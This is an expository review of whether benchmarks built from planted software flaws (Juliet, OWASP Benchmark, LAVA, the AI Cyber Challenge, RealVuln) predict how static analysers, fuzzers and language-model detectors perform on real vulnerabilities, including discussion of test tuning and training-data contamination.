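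The other reason is that real code can be harder even when the type of flaw is the same. Path traversal (escaping the permitted folder) is in both sets. SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs and CodeQL caught all the planted cases but only 16.7% of the CVEs, apparently 3 out of 18. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval, about 6% to 39%, is still far below 100%.

Li and colleagues compare one case of each kind. Reduced to their structure, they look like this:

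```
planted:   name = value of a cookie
           open the file (folder + name)

real:      when the object is created:
               this.path = tidy up (path)
           later, in another method:
               load the file at this.path
```

In the planted case, the dangerous value goes straight from the cookie to the file within a few lines. In the real one, the program stores the value in an object and a different method uses it later, so the tool has to connect the two and notice that the program's attempt to clean the value leaves something dangerous in it. CodeQL's standard rule for path traversal treats a value as safe once the program has checked it in any way, but many real flaws come from inadequate checks. Planted suites can test whether a tool follows a value between methods, as Juliet's data-flow variants do. Inadequate cleaning is harder to plant, because someone has to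 think of a plausible fix that fails.

Some programs are also too large for a tool to analyze at all. CodeQL produced no results for Binutils, a set of programs for handling compiled code, after more than two weeks and several attempts. Lipp and colleagues scored it as finding none of the 59 flaws there, which made up almost a third of the test. Programs of a page or two would never cause this problem.

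Real flaws vary in difficulty, however. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi cite a study of SQL injection in eight web services, in which three static analysers found 39%, 82% and 100% of the flaws that experts had identified. SQL injection, in which user input goes into a database query, often has the same simple structure as the planted path-traversal case. How closely a test resembles its target may therefore matter more than whether someone planted the flaw.

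### Published flaws are a biased sample too

CVE records are the best criterion these studies had, but they are a poor sample of the flaws that developers make. If developers run an analyser while writing a program and fix what it reports, those flaws never reach a release or get a CVE record. The flaws that do are disproportionately those the analyser missed. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyser, so the effect could be large. A tool that finds 13% of published flaws might find a much larger share of the flaws in a first draft.

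This argument applies more to the level of recall than to the ranking, but it doesn't apply equally to every tool. Developers of the sampled programs may have already used a popular free tool to fix the flaws it is good at finding, but not a rarely used one. Popularity would then lower a tool's ranking on CVEs. None of these studies measured how often the affected projects had used the tools under test.

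Published flaws can also cluster. Of the 57 deserialization CVEs, 38 came from one library, jackson-databind, and the tools found none of them. These count as 38 failures, although a single gap in the tools' rules could account for most of them. Without that library, the share of flaws found rises from 12.7% to about 17% for the best tool and from 29% to 38% for all seven together. Juliet has the same weakness to a greater degree, with about 30 variants of each flaw.

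Horusec also comes with a separate program that checks whether a project uses library versions with known vulnerabilities. This program identified another 49 of the CVEs, more than twice as many as Horusec's own rules did. Li and colleagues left these out of the comparison because the program does not analyse code. That was the right decision for comparing static analysers, but someone who installed Horusec to protect a project would have had the 49 warnings too.

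### Tuning to the test

Toolmakers have a reason to tune their products to a public suite, and the OWASP Benchmark makes this easy. Its answer key is public, and its harmless cases repeat a limited number of tricks, such as swapping in a fixed value. A developer who studies the false alarms can write a rule for each trick and remove dozens of them at once. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since recognising that a fixed value is harmless is a real improvement. But if the trick is common in the suite and rare elsewhere, the rule raises the score far more than it helps with ordinary code.

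Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a vendor has improved a tool or tuned it to the test suite. SonarSource, for example, reported its score of 84 after discarding some of the cases. The free edition of SonarQube that Li and colleagues tested had an F-score of 27.0% on the full suite. These figures cover different cases, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of tuning, but it does show that a buyer can infer little from a product's name and a single score.

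Contrast came first on the OWASP Benchmark, which is public, but found almost nothing elsewhere. Tuning the tool to the benchmark would produce these results, but so could a difference in the kind of code tested. The benchmark's cases all start from a web request, while many of the CVEs are in libraries such as jackson-databind, which receive data from other code. An analyser that follows data from web requests might have nowhere to start in a library. Li and colleagues did not test either explanation.

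New test cases would help to show whether a tool was tuned to the public suite or merely specialises in web applications. If testers wrote new web applications with the same kinds of flaw but different surrounding code, a tuned tool's score should fall sharply, while a specialised tool should keep most of its score. The custom suites that CAS planned could serve a similar purpose. Testers could also compare successive versions of one tool on the public suite and on real flaws, to see whether gains on the suite carry over. None of these three studies included either test.

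### The suites as a check of basic competence

Defenders of the suites can reply that nobody should have expected them to predict performance on real software, since both NSA and OWASP warned users about this from early on. On this view, the suites can screen out tools that lack basic ability, but passing doesn't show that a tool will perform well on real software.

The reply is partly right for single weakness types. Horusec and Insider both found none of the planted path-traversal flaws, and Li and colleagues traced the reason in each case. Horusec had three rules for this weakness, all simple text searches for particular ways of declaring an input. Insider had no rule for it, although its makers said the tool covered OWASP's list of the ten most serious web risks. A buyer would want to know both facts, and short programs with known flaws are an easy way to discover them. Failure on a simple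 case is also easier to interpret than failure on a CVE, which might result from the program's size or a dispute over the flaw's location.

The overall score is much less useful for this purpose. Horusec's rules were especially good at finding flaws in how programs read XML files, but the OWASP Benchmark does not test for these, so Horusec's low score did not reflect what it did best. If a buyer had required an F-score of at least 50%, Contrast, SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs and Semgrep would have passed. These three tools found an average of 9 CVEs each under the strict rule, while the four rejected tools averaged about 11.

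## Do flaws planted inside real programs behave like real ones?

Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark consist of short exercises, and static analysers missed many naturally occurring flaws because real code was longer and more tangled. Planting flaws in real programs could in principle fix this and give a test all three properties NIST wanted: representative code, ground truth and enough flaws for statistics.

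The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, made 7,770 test cases for its STONESOUP programme by inserting snippets of flawed code into 16 open-source programs written in C and Java. Each case came with safe inputs, inputs that triggered the flaw, and the expected outputs. Delaitre and colleagues judged the flaws unrepresentative of programmers' mistakes, because the snippets had no connection to the data or control flow of the programs around them. A tool could analyse a snippet almost in isolation, so the surrounding program added little difficulty.

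NIST tried to do better in its sixth exposition by building flaws into code that the program already used. It planted 26 in Wireshark 1.2.0, which also had the 49 recorded organic flaws mentioned earlier. Eight of the eleven analysers tested found at least one flaw:

| Analyser | Organic flaws found (of 49) | Planted flaws found (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool C | 9 | 8 |
| Tool B | 8 | 5 |
| Tool D | 5 | 8 |
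| Tool K | 5 | 3 |
| Tool E | 3 | 9 |
| Tool H | 3 | 9 |
| Tool F | 1 | 11 |
| Tool G | 0 | 8 |

These tools found 29% of the planted flaws on average but only 9% of the organic ones. Tool F was best on the planted flaws and second worst on the organic ones, and the rank correlation between results on the two kinds of flaw is about −0.6. It rises to about 0.3 if we include the three analysers that found no flaws of either kind. Results on the planted flaws therefore showed which tools failed completely on Wireshark, but not which of the others was best.

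Delaitre and colleagues suggest that the planted flaws were simpler on average. Some, however, were hard for static analysers to find. In nine of the 26, NIST had added a large offset to a valid memory address, and a static analyser can hardly distinguish the resulting address from a legitimate one. Tool F found none of these nine but 11 of the other 17.

The results were closer in DSpace, a Java program for running digital archives, where all the flaws were cross-site scripting. Five tools found an average of 54% of the 18 organic flaws and 68% of the 12 planted ones, and the tools ranked in almost the same order on both sets. It may be easier to plant realistic flaws when the organic ones are fairly simple.

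### LAVA and the fuzzers

LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), a tool released in 2016, plants flaws that depend on the program's input. It runs the program on a sample file and tracks what happens to the bytes. Some bytes barely affect what the program does. LAVA adds code that saves a few of them and checks their value later:

```
saved = four bytes of the input that the program hardly uses
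...
if saved == 1234567890:
    write outside the permitted memory
```

Only one of the about 4.3 billion values that four bytes can hold triggers this flaw, so ordinary files don't crash the program. LAVA also supplies an input that crashes it, which proves the flaw is real. LAVA can plant thousands of flaws in minutes.

LAVA's developers used it to make LAVA-M, a set of four small Unix utilities. Three have a few dozen planted flaws each and the fourth, `who`, has more than 2,000, so the total number of flaws a fuzzer finds mostly reflects its performance on `who`.

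LAVA-M soon became a standard test. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and counted five fuzzers that researchers had evaluated on LAVA-M within two years. It was attractive partly because flaws were easy to count, since each crash reveals which planted flaw caused it. When Klees and colleagues fuzzed a real program, `cxxfilt`, a common method of removing duplicates left more than 57,000 supposedly distinct crashes, but nine patches fixed them all.

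Researchers could therefore use LAVA-M to count exactly how many planted flaws a fuzzer had triggered. But Klees and colleagues knew of no independent study of how realistic the suite was, so it was unknown whether that count indicated anything about the fuzzer's ability to find other flaws. They leaned towards testing on real programs with known flaws. They had similar doubts about the other popular suite, 296 programs with planted flaws that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had commissioned for a contest. These programs averaged only 1,774 lines. Three teams had tested their fuzzers on subsets of 126, 63 and 17 programs, which makes their scores hard to compare.

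By then LAVA's developers had shown that fairly simple techniques could find effectively all the flaws in LAVA-M. These techniques work because the number that triggers each flaw is written in the program. A tester can extract the constants in the program into a list, called a dictionary, for the fuzzer to try. Or the fuzzer can split the program's check for the number into four comparisons, one for each byte. It can then detect when a single byte is right, so once it is changing the correct bytes of the input, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of up to 4.3 billion.

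Real programs also compare input with fixed numbers, for example to recognise a file format, so these techniques are useful there too. But they matter far more on LAVA's flaws than they would on most organic ones. In tests by Bundt and colleagues, the popular fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws (2%) without a dictionary and 655 (76%) with one. If two fuzzers are compared on such flaws, the result could easily depend mostly on which one was given a dictionary.

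Klees and colleagues proposed regularly replacing part of any standard suite so that developers could not tune their fuzzers to it. They mentioned Rode0day, a recurring competition with new targets, as one attempt at this. But LAVA planted most of Rode0day's flaws too, so a fuzzer tuned to the way LAVA plants flaws would have an advantage even on new targets.

### Planted and organic flaws in the same programs

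Bundt and colleagues used Rode0day's programs to test whether success on planted flaws carries over to real ones. Three of the five researchers had helped create LAVA, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

The study tested eight fuzzers on 20 targets, the four LAVA-M programs and 16 from Rode0day. The Rode0day targets were versions of ten open-source programs, including the database SQLite. Each run lasted between one and 28 days, and the whole study took 83.5 years of processor time.

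In the Rode0day targets, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 planted flaws, or 85%. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in a single image decoder, where the planting method did not guarantee that anyone could trigger the flaws. Excluding that decoder, the fuzzers found 94%.

Three of the targets were old enough to contain organic flaws that had since become public:

| Program | Planted flaws found | Known organic flaws found |
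|---|---|---|
| file (identifies file types) | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| SQLite (database) | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump (analyses network traffic) | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
| Total | 155 of 204 | 0 of 50 |

The programs, fuzzers and computing time were the same for both columns, so differences between programs cannot explain the gap. But the experiment's setup made many of the 50 organic flaws hard or impossible to find. Bundt and colleagues had triggering inputs for 17 of the organic flaws in tcpdump, and all 17 needed command-line options that the experiment did not use, so no fuzzer could have reached them by changing the input file. Most of the organic flaws also corrupt memory without visibly crashing the program, unless the tester turns on a memory checker. The researchers left it off because LAVA's flaws cause crashes without it.

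If all 50 flaws had been fair targets, finding none would suggest that the fuzzers' recall on such flaws was below about 6%. But in `file`, only two of the four known flaws could crash the program without the memory checker, and finding neither is compatible with a recall of up to about 78%.

In later work, improved versions of two of the fuzzers, AFL++ and Honggfuzz, found three of the four organic flaws in file, though only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour run. The original fuzzers had found all 72 planted flaws.

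The study doesn't show whether fuzzers rank the same on planted flaws as on organic ones. QSYM found the most planted flaws on ten of the 16 Rode0day targets, probably because it can compute an input that satisfies a condition in the program instead of trying inputs until one works. But none of the eight fuzzers found any organic flaws, so there was no organic ranking to compare. In the Wireshark test, the analysers found enough organic flaws to be ranked on them, and that ranking conflicted with the one based on planted flaws.

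### Distance from the main path

Bundt and colleagues also measured how close the fuzzers came to the organic flaws. The missing memory checker affects this evidence less, because a fuzzer can reach the flawed code even if the program doesn't crash.

They ran inputs known to trigger the organic flaws and recorded which blocks of code were executed. In SQLite, the fuzzers had never reached 3,507 of those 10,454 blocks, or 34%. In `file`, the fuzzers had missed only 13 of 1,831, but those 13 lay behind conditions that none of them satisfied.

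The researchers then defined a program's "main path" as the steps between blocks that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. Of the 204 planted flaws in the three programs, 172 were at most one step away from it, including all of those in file. A fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions off the main path to reach the two organic flaws in file that needed no memory checker.

LAVA's method explains this. It plants flaws along the route that a sample input takes through the program so that it can guarantee some input will trigger them. Fuzzers also start from sample inputs, so they begin close to the flaws. A tool could plant flaws farther from that route, but it would then have to find inputs that reach them, which is the problem fuzzers are trying to solve. EvilCoder, another planting tool, analyzes the code without running it and then removes security checks. Its flaws need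 not lie on a known route, but it cannot guarantee that they are real. There is therefore a tradeoff between ground truth and realism even when the host program is genuine.

Distance matters because it affects how much computation a search needs. Bundt and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of flaws found near familiar code, but exponentially as a fuzzer tries to reach new code. If that is right, a fuzzer could find nearly all the planted flaws and still need an impractical amount of time to reach the organic ones. Even the 28-day runs would be too short for that.

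Some planted flaws in Rode0day were meant to be harder. In one variant, which Bundt and colleagues developed, a flaw is triggered only if three values from the input satisfy an equation, such as:

```
x × y − z = C
```

C is a constant chosen for that flaw. A dictionary should help little with the full equation, since no single value solves it, but several fuzzers set x and y to zero, which left only one unknown, in −z = C. For one flaw of this general kind, in tcpdump, the fuzzer Angora typically needed about 100 seconds and QSYM a little over two hours. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days.

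The easier LAVA-M flaws took a median of about one minute to find, the easier Rode0day flaws four minutes, and the harder Rode0day flaws about three hours. Flaws that people had planted by hand were about as hard to find as those from the improved version of LAVA, although there were few of them. Making the trigger more complicated does not make a flaw much harder to find if it is still next to code that every fuzzer reaches.

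As with the static analysers, the published flaws are a biased sample. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing the file program continuously for years, so the easy flaws were probably gone. A new program might well have organic flaws close to its main path, and LAVA's flaws could imitate those reasonably well. The comparison counts more heavily against LAVA as a test of attacks on mature software, where attackers have to use whatever flaws earlier searches missed. Bundt and colleagues concluded that testers can keep planting flaws but need to put them in less accessible places and make them depend on the input in more realistic ways.

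### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA relied more on human judgement when it planted flaws for its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models, usually together with fuzzers, to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program fail. The contest therefore tested whether systems could trigger and patch flaws, but not whether they could exploit them.

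*SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) describes how the organisers tried to make the flaws realistic. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past flaws but not copying them, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. A few of the supposedly planted flaws were real ones that the organisers had discovered while preparing the contest or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings. The setting also imitated ordinary software development. For 33 of the 63 flaws in the final, a system had to search a whole project. For the other 30, it received a proposed code change and had to check whether the change introduced a flaw.

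The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The results below, which pool all the teams, come from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025):

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
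| Organic flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The systems also produced patches for 11 of the organic flaws in the final, all in Java programs. Unlike Bundt and colleagues' fuzzers, these systems did well on planted flaws and also found organic ones. According to DARPA, every team found at least one organic flaw. That includes Lacrosse, whose system earned only 1.5 points for triggering planted flaws, compared with 79.6 for the winner, Team Atlanta.

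Many of the planted flaws were easy, which makes the 86% less impressive. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C. They had an advantage over the contestants because they aimed the fuzzer only at entry points that led to planted flaws. The organisers had also made some of the C flaws easy on purpose, to test patching. The contestants found 22 (76%) of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed. That rate is still high, and it is better evidence than the 86% of what language models added.

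An ordinary fuzzer found each of the 34 planted flaws within six hours. Flaws like these would be unlikely to go undetected for long in a project that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously, so they poorly represent the real flaws that remain in mature code. They more closely resemble mistakes in a new change that nobody has fuzzed yet.

The proposed changes with a planted flaw altered between 163 and 1,407 lines, while those without one altered at least 3,200 and in one case more than a million. A system could have told the two groups apart by size alone. Zhang and colleagues do not suggest that any team did this, but planting flaws can create such shortcuts by accident.

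The contest score also depended heavily on whether a system kept running. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final, and Team Atlanta gained much of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have placed in the top three. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta. Reliability is useful in practice, but a system with a low score was not necessarily bad at finding flaws.

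### Comparing 54 out of 63 with 18 out of an unknown number

The systems found 18 organic flaws, which proves that they could find flaws nobody had planted. Their recall on organic flaws can't be calculated and compared with the 86%, because nobody knows how many the programs contained. Recall would be 90% if there were 20 organic flaws that the systems could in principle have triggered, but only 9% if there were 200.

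We could estimate the total by assuming that organic flaws were exactly as easy to find as planted ones:

```
organic flaws present = organic flaws found / recall on planted flaws
                      = 18 / 0.86
                      = about 21
```

On this assumption, only about three organic flaws remained undiscovered in 24 open-source projects, including a recent version of Wireshark with nearly five million lines of code. That is hard to believe, because NIST found 49 recorded vulnerabilities in one old version of Wireshark. The organic flaws were probably harder to find than the planted ones, but the contest data cannot show how much harder.

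Even the counts are less certain than they appear. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the number of planted flaws at 70, which made recall 77%. DARPA later corrected the number to 63, which alone raised recall to 86%. For organic flaws, Zhang and colleagues' chart of results has 25 entries, not 18. Someone has to decide which crashes have the same cause, and the `cxxfilt` experiment showed that this decision can change a count enormously. Nine of the 25 entries are in one Java library for handling PDF files, so they may not be independent successes.

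The rise from one organic flaw found in the semifinal to 18 in the final is encouraging but doesn't measure improvement, because the final covered more projects and gave teams far more freedom in how they ran their systems. Recall on planted flaws does adjust for the number of flaws available, but not for their difficulty.

The organisers could have scored tools against a second set of known flaws by using old versions of programs whose naturally occurring flaws are on record, as NIST did with Wireshark. This works reasonably well for static analysers and fuzzers, but language models may have seen the recorded flaws in their training data.

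## What do language models' scores on these suites show?

A language model can flag flaws in code, as a static analyser does. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies of such detectors from January 2020 to June 2025, nearly half of them published in 2024. Many of the studies used their own datasets and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Researchers can at least run models and static analysers on the same cases in Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark.

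In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities*, Khare, Dutta and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's CodeLlama. They drew 500 flawed and 500 sound samples from each of five datasets: the OWASP Benchmark and the Java and C/C++ parts of both Juliet and CVEFixes. CVEFixes contains functions from open-source programs before and after developers fixed a CVE. They left out cases spread over several files, which excluded some of Juliet's longest data-flow variants.

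The version first posted in 2023 gave GPT-4 F-scores of 0.79 on the OWASP Benchmark, 0.86 on Juliet's Java cases and 0.89 on its C/C++ cases. These came from a prompt that told the model to trace the data through the code and then check its own answer. On real C/C++ functions the same prompt scored only 0.25, while the best prompt scored 0.62. The final version, from 2024, omits the self-check, and its best scores for GPT-4 on the planted suites are much lower:

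| | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 F-score | GPT-4 Youden × 100 | CodeQL F-score | CodeQL Youden × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark | 55% | 0.69 | 10 | 0.72 | 26 |
| Juliet Java | 70% | 0.76 | 40 | 0.94 | 88 |
| Juliet C/C++ | 59% | 0.70 | 18 | 0.61 | 44 |
| CVEFixes Java | 53% | 0.56 | 6 | not run | not run |
| CVEFixes C/C++ | 52% | 0.61 | 4 | not run | not run |

When half the samples in a set are flawed, the Youden index equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the Youden figures here follow from the accuracies. They are less flattering than the F-scores. Flagging every sample in such a set would give an F-score of 0.67, and GPT-4 came close to doing this on the OWASP Benchmark, where it flagged every flawed case and about 90% of the harmless ones. On Juliet's C/C++ cases, GPT-4 beat CodeQL on F-score even though CodeQL was much better at telling flawed code from sound code.

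In an appendix that adds newer models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached 76% accuracy on Juliet's Java cases, but only 52% on each of the two sets of real functions with the same prompt. All of these models are now obsolete. OpenAI's Astra has since found previously unknown flaws in V8, so GPT-4's results are weak evidence of what current models can do and more useful as evidence about the tests.

### Contamination and shortcuts

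Both suites have been public for over a decade, along with their answer keys. This has little effect on a rule-based analyser's score unless its developers tune the rules to the suite. But a language model's training data may include the cases and their labels, even if nobody intended it.

Shortcuts are a separate problem, because they would help a model that had never seen the suite. An analyser usually ignores comments and the names that programmers choose, but a language model reads them. In simplified form, a Juliet case might change like this when researchers clean it:

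```
as published:   function bad():
                    // FLAW: data may be zero
                    result = 100 / data

cleaned:        function f17():
                    result = 100 / data
```

Cleaning a whole suite takes some care. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which presents a model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, removed comments, CWE numbers and the words "good" and "bad" from Juliet, including from messages the programs print. It also removed the package declarations at the top of the Java files. *Beyond True or False* (2026) had to remove markers named OMITBAD and OMITGOOD, which tell the compiler to leave out one version of the code.

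Tamberg and Bahsi (2024), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 578 cleaned Java files from Juliet. For each of 17 weakness types, there were 17 files with the flaw and 17 without it. The model had to name the right type or a closely related one, which is harder than saying only whether a file is flawed.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F-score | Youden × 100 |
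|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 46% | 45% | 0.48 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best prompt | 59% | 20% | 0.66 | 39 |
| CodeQL, best settings | 47% | 8% | 0.61 | 39 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 53% | 8% | 0.66 | 45 |

With the best prompt, which told it to trace the data, criticise its own answer and then improve it, GPT-4 Turbo found more flaws than either analyser but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The comparison slightly favours the model because Tamberg and Bahsi picked the best of 23 prompting strategies using the same 578 files. CodeQL's F-score of 0.61 is far below the 0.94 that Khare and colleagues measured on Juliet's Java cases. The two teams chose different weakness types and weighted them differently, so a Juliet score means little unless the reader knows which cases were selected.

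Tamberg and Bahsi did not run the model on the original files, so their results don't show how much the names had helped it. Khare and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They took 100 samples per dataset that a model had judged correctly, then renamed variables, inserted code that never runs, or added branches, without changing what the program did. GPT-4 lost at most 2% of its accuracy on Juliet but up to 23% on real code. CodeLlama-7B had the highest accuracy of the five models on Juliet's Java cases, 77%, but lost 39% on average over planted and real code.

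GPT-4's stability on Juliet is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. With the prompt used in this experiment, the model flagged at least 95% of the vulnerable code but also most of the sound code, so about 70% of its correct answers on the Java cases and 80% on the C/C++ cases were "vulnerable". A model that nearly always answers "vulnerable" will keep doing so after someone renames a variable. CodeLlama-7B's collapse is also ambiguous, because the altered code often caused it to stop following the instructions.

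Names are sometimes a fair clue. On real Java code, GPT-3.5 took a function called `csrftokenhandler` as a sign that the program had protection against forged requests. A human reviewer would probably do the same, and in an honest programmer's code the inference is usually sound. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes a tension between the help that informative names give a model and the need for a reliable model to give the same answer when renaming leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The word "bad" in Juliet is an unfair clue because developers don't label their mistakes that way.

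Cleaning the names also leaves the repeated structure of the cases intact. *ROMEO* (2021) compiled Juliet into assembly language, the low-level instructions a processor runs, which removed the comments, and then renamed the remaining symbols. Its trained detector still reached 96.9% accuracy. The paper checked for leaked labels using one of Juliet's weakness types, the suspicious comment, which leaves no trace in compiled code. On those cases, a detector without leaked labels can do no better than answer "sound" every time, which scores 80.6%. ROMEO's detector scored 77.4%. Leaked labels are therefore an unlikely explanation for its success, but it could still have learnt Juliet's templates, since each flaw appears in about 30 variants.

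Khare and colleagues showed that what a model learns from a test suite can transfer poorly to real code. They tested LineVul, a smaller model that researchers train specifically to detect vulnerabilities. After training on part of Juliet's C/C++ cases, LineVul classified the held-out cases with 100% accuracy. The same trained model scored 50% on real C/C++ functions from CVEFixes, no better than chance. The researchers had removed obvious hints such as vulnerability names, so these cannot easily explain the perfect score.

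Incidental patterns in the test cases can also lower scores. With the data-tracing prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 40% on both halves of Juliet, because it flagged sound cases more often than flawed ones. Random guessing would score about 50%, so some consistent difference between the two kinds of case must have skewed its answers. Perhaps it was the extra code in Juliet's fixed versions, but Khare and colleagues did not test this.

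### OpenAnt's case against the suites

In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) describe an open-source system they built that uses Anthropic's Claude models to find vulnerabilities in whole projects. They argue that developers should not judge language-model detectors by benchmark scores alone, because Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark are probably in the models' training data and the suites' naming conventions reveal answers. They support this with figures from other research, some of which relate to these suites only indirectly.

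Korda and Evron cite a finding from LessLeak-Bench, a study of 83 software-engineering benchmarks, that models' pass rates are up to 4.9 times higher on leaked test items than on others. That figure is the top of a range across software-engineering benchmarks, not an estimate for Juliet. Leaked items might also be easier than the rest, for instance because simple, popular exercises get copied more often.

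They also cite a 2023 study by Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, which found that 20–71% of labels in common vulnerability datasets were wrong and 17–99% of samples were duplicates. The duplication is relevant to Juliet because it has many variants. But the figures vary too much between datasets to show how far to distrust a particular one. Datasets built from real CVEs also have bad labels, so bad labels are not a reason to abandon planted flaws in particular.

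The third figure is that detection accuracy is 10.5% higher on synthetic datasets than on real ones. It appears beside a discussion of PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities, but it comes from a paper by Khare and colleagues, which OpenAnt's reference list gives under another author's name. In that paper's final results, GPT-4's best accuracy averages 61% on the three planted sets and 54% on the two real ones, a gap of about 8 percentage points.

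That gap is small because GPT-4 did poorly on both kinds of code. If it had memorised the OWASP Benchmark's answers and could recall them, it would not have flagged 90% of the harmless cases. Contamination therefore seems to have helped GPT-4 little on that suite. Stronger models may be better at recalling what they have read, and neither paper measured how much contamination raises such models' scores on the two suites.

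As Korda and Evron point out, a Juliet file name such as "CWE89_SQL_Injection" reveals the weakness type. It doesn't reveal whether a particular function is flawed, because the file also contains the fixed versions. The file name therefore helps a model most when the model has to identify the type. It adds almost nothing in a yes-or-no test that already tells the model which type to look for, as two of Khare and colleagues' prompts did.

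OpenAnt's developers tested it instead on eight popular open-source projects containing 64,132 functions in total. The system discarded functions that outside input could not reach, then used a model to look for flaws in the rest and to judge whether a remote attacker could exploit them. This left 190 candidates, of which the system reproduced 144 (76%) in isolated test environments.

This is better evidence of practical use than a Juliet score, but a model wrote the tests that confirmed the findings, so the same misunderstanding of the program could affect both a finding and its confirmation. Without an answer key, the experiment also can't measure what share of the flaws OpenAnt found. It had only two confirmed findings in Rails, a mature web framework, which could mean that Rails has few flaws or that OpenAnt missed many.

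### RealVuln and the order of the scanners

In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) reviewed 26 whole Python web applications by hand and labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are places that look dangerous but are safe. They tested three rule-based scanners, ten general-purpose language models and two specialised security systems against these labels. The language models worked as agents that could search the files and run commands, and all received the same prompt.

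RealVuln's applications are deliberately vulnerable programs that people wrote for teaching or hacking competitions, although the paper's title refers to "real-world code". RealVuln is therefore another test of planted flaws, in programs with a more realistic structure than Juliet's. The programs contain about one flaw for every 30 lines, which makes high precision much easier to achieve than in ordinary software.

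Nine of the fifteen scanners illustrate the range of results:

| Scanner | Kind | Recall | Precision | F-score × 100 | F3 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised | 81% | 39% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 50% | 79% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 49% | 77% | 60.1 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 46% | 79% | 57.8 | 47.7 |
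| Grok 3 | General-purpose | 20% | 84% | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Semgrep | Rule-based | 18% | 21% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk | Rule-based | 17% | 28% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialised | 8% | 61% | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| SonarQube | Rule-based | 7% | 61% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

Pellew and Raza rank the scanners by F3, a version of the F-score that weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. Kolega.Dev comes first, and they disclose that they work for the company that makes it. Its lead depends on the choice of measure, because on the ordinary F-score it falls to sixth, behind five general-purpose models. Pellew and Raza's own table therefore contradicts their claim that specialised systems beat general-purpose models under every weighting they tried. The other specialised system, SecLab Taskflow Agent, came below every general-purpose model on all three measures. Every general-purpose model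 also beat every rule-based scanner on all three.

Some models also lost points because they didn't complete every application. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 19 of the 26, and the headline score counts every flaw in the other seven as missed. Its low rank relative to Sonnet therefore partly reflects reliability rather than skill at reading code.

We cannot say whether this order matches the order on the older suites, because Pellew and Raza did not run the same scanners on them. Li and colleagues' Java study also tested Semgrep and SonarQube. Semgrep scored higher in both planted tests, but the two tied on real CVEs under the strict rule. The models beat the rule-based scanners here, whereas CodeQL beat GPT-4 in Khare and colleagues' tests. Any of several differences might explain this reversal. The models here are newer and could explore a whole application, while GPT-4 saw one snippet, and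 the scanners and programming language are also different.

Semgrep's F-score was 79.8% on the OWASP Benchmark and 18.9% on RealVuln, both of which are planted tests. The tests differ in programming language and in how they count findings, so the gap doesn't measure a decline in Semgrep's performance. But it shows that scores can differ as much between two planted tests as between a planted test and a test on real flaws.

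RealVuln does not solve contamination either. Its applications are public, and published walkthroughs explain some of the flaws and were used by Pellew and Raza as evidence for some labels. They hope the traps will expose memorisation, because a model that has memorised only which files are vulnerable could still flag the safe code in them. The traps work in that case, but not against a model that has memorised a walkthrough and can flag only the lines that contain the flaws. Pellew and Raza plan to add applications published after the models' training data ends.

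### Do good scores on cleaned cases show reasoning?

Removing the clues from planted suites, or generating new cases, might make a high score evidence of reasoning about code. Some results support this. Tamberg and Bahsi used the same model and the same cleaned files throughout, yet better prompting raised the Youden index from 1 to 39, mostly by cutting false alarms from 131 to 57. If GPT-4 Turbo had been relying only on remembered labels, tracing the data and criticising its first answer probably would not have helped so much.

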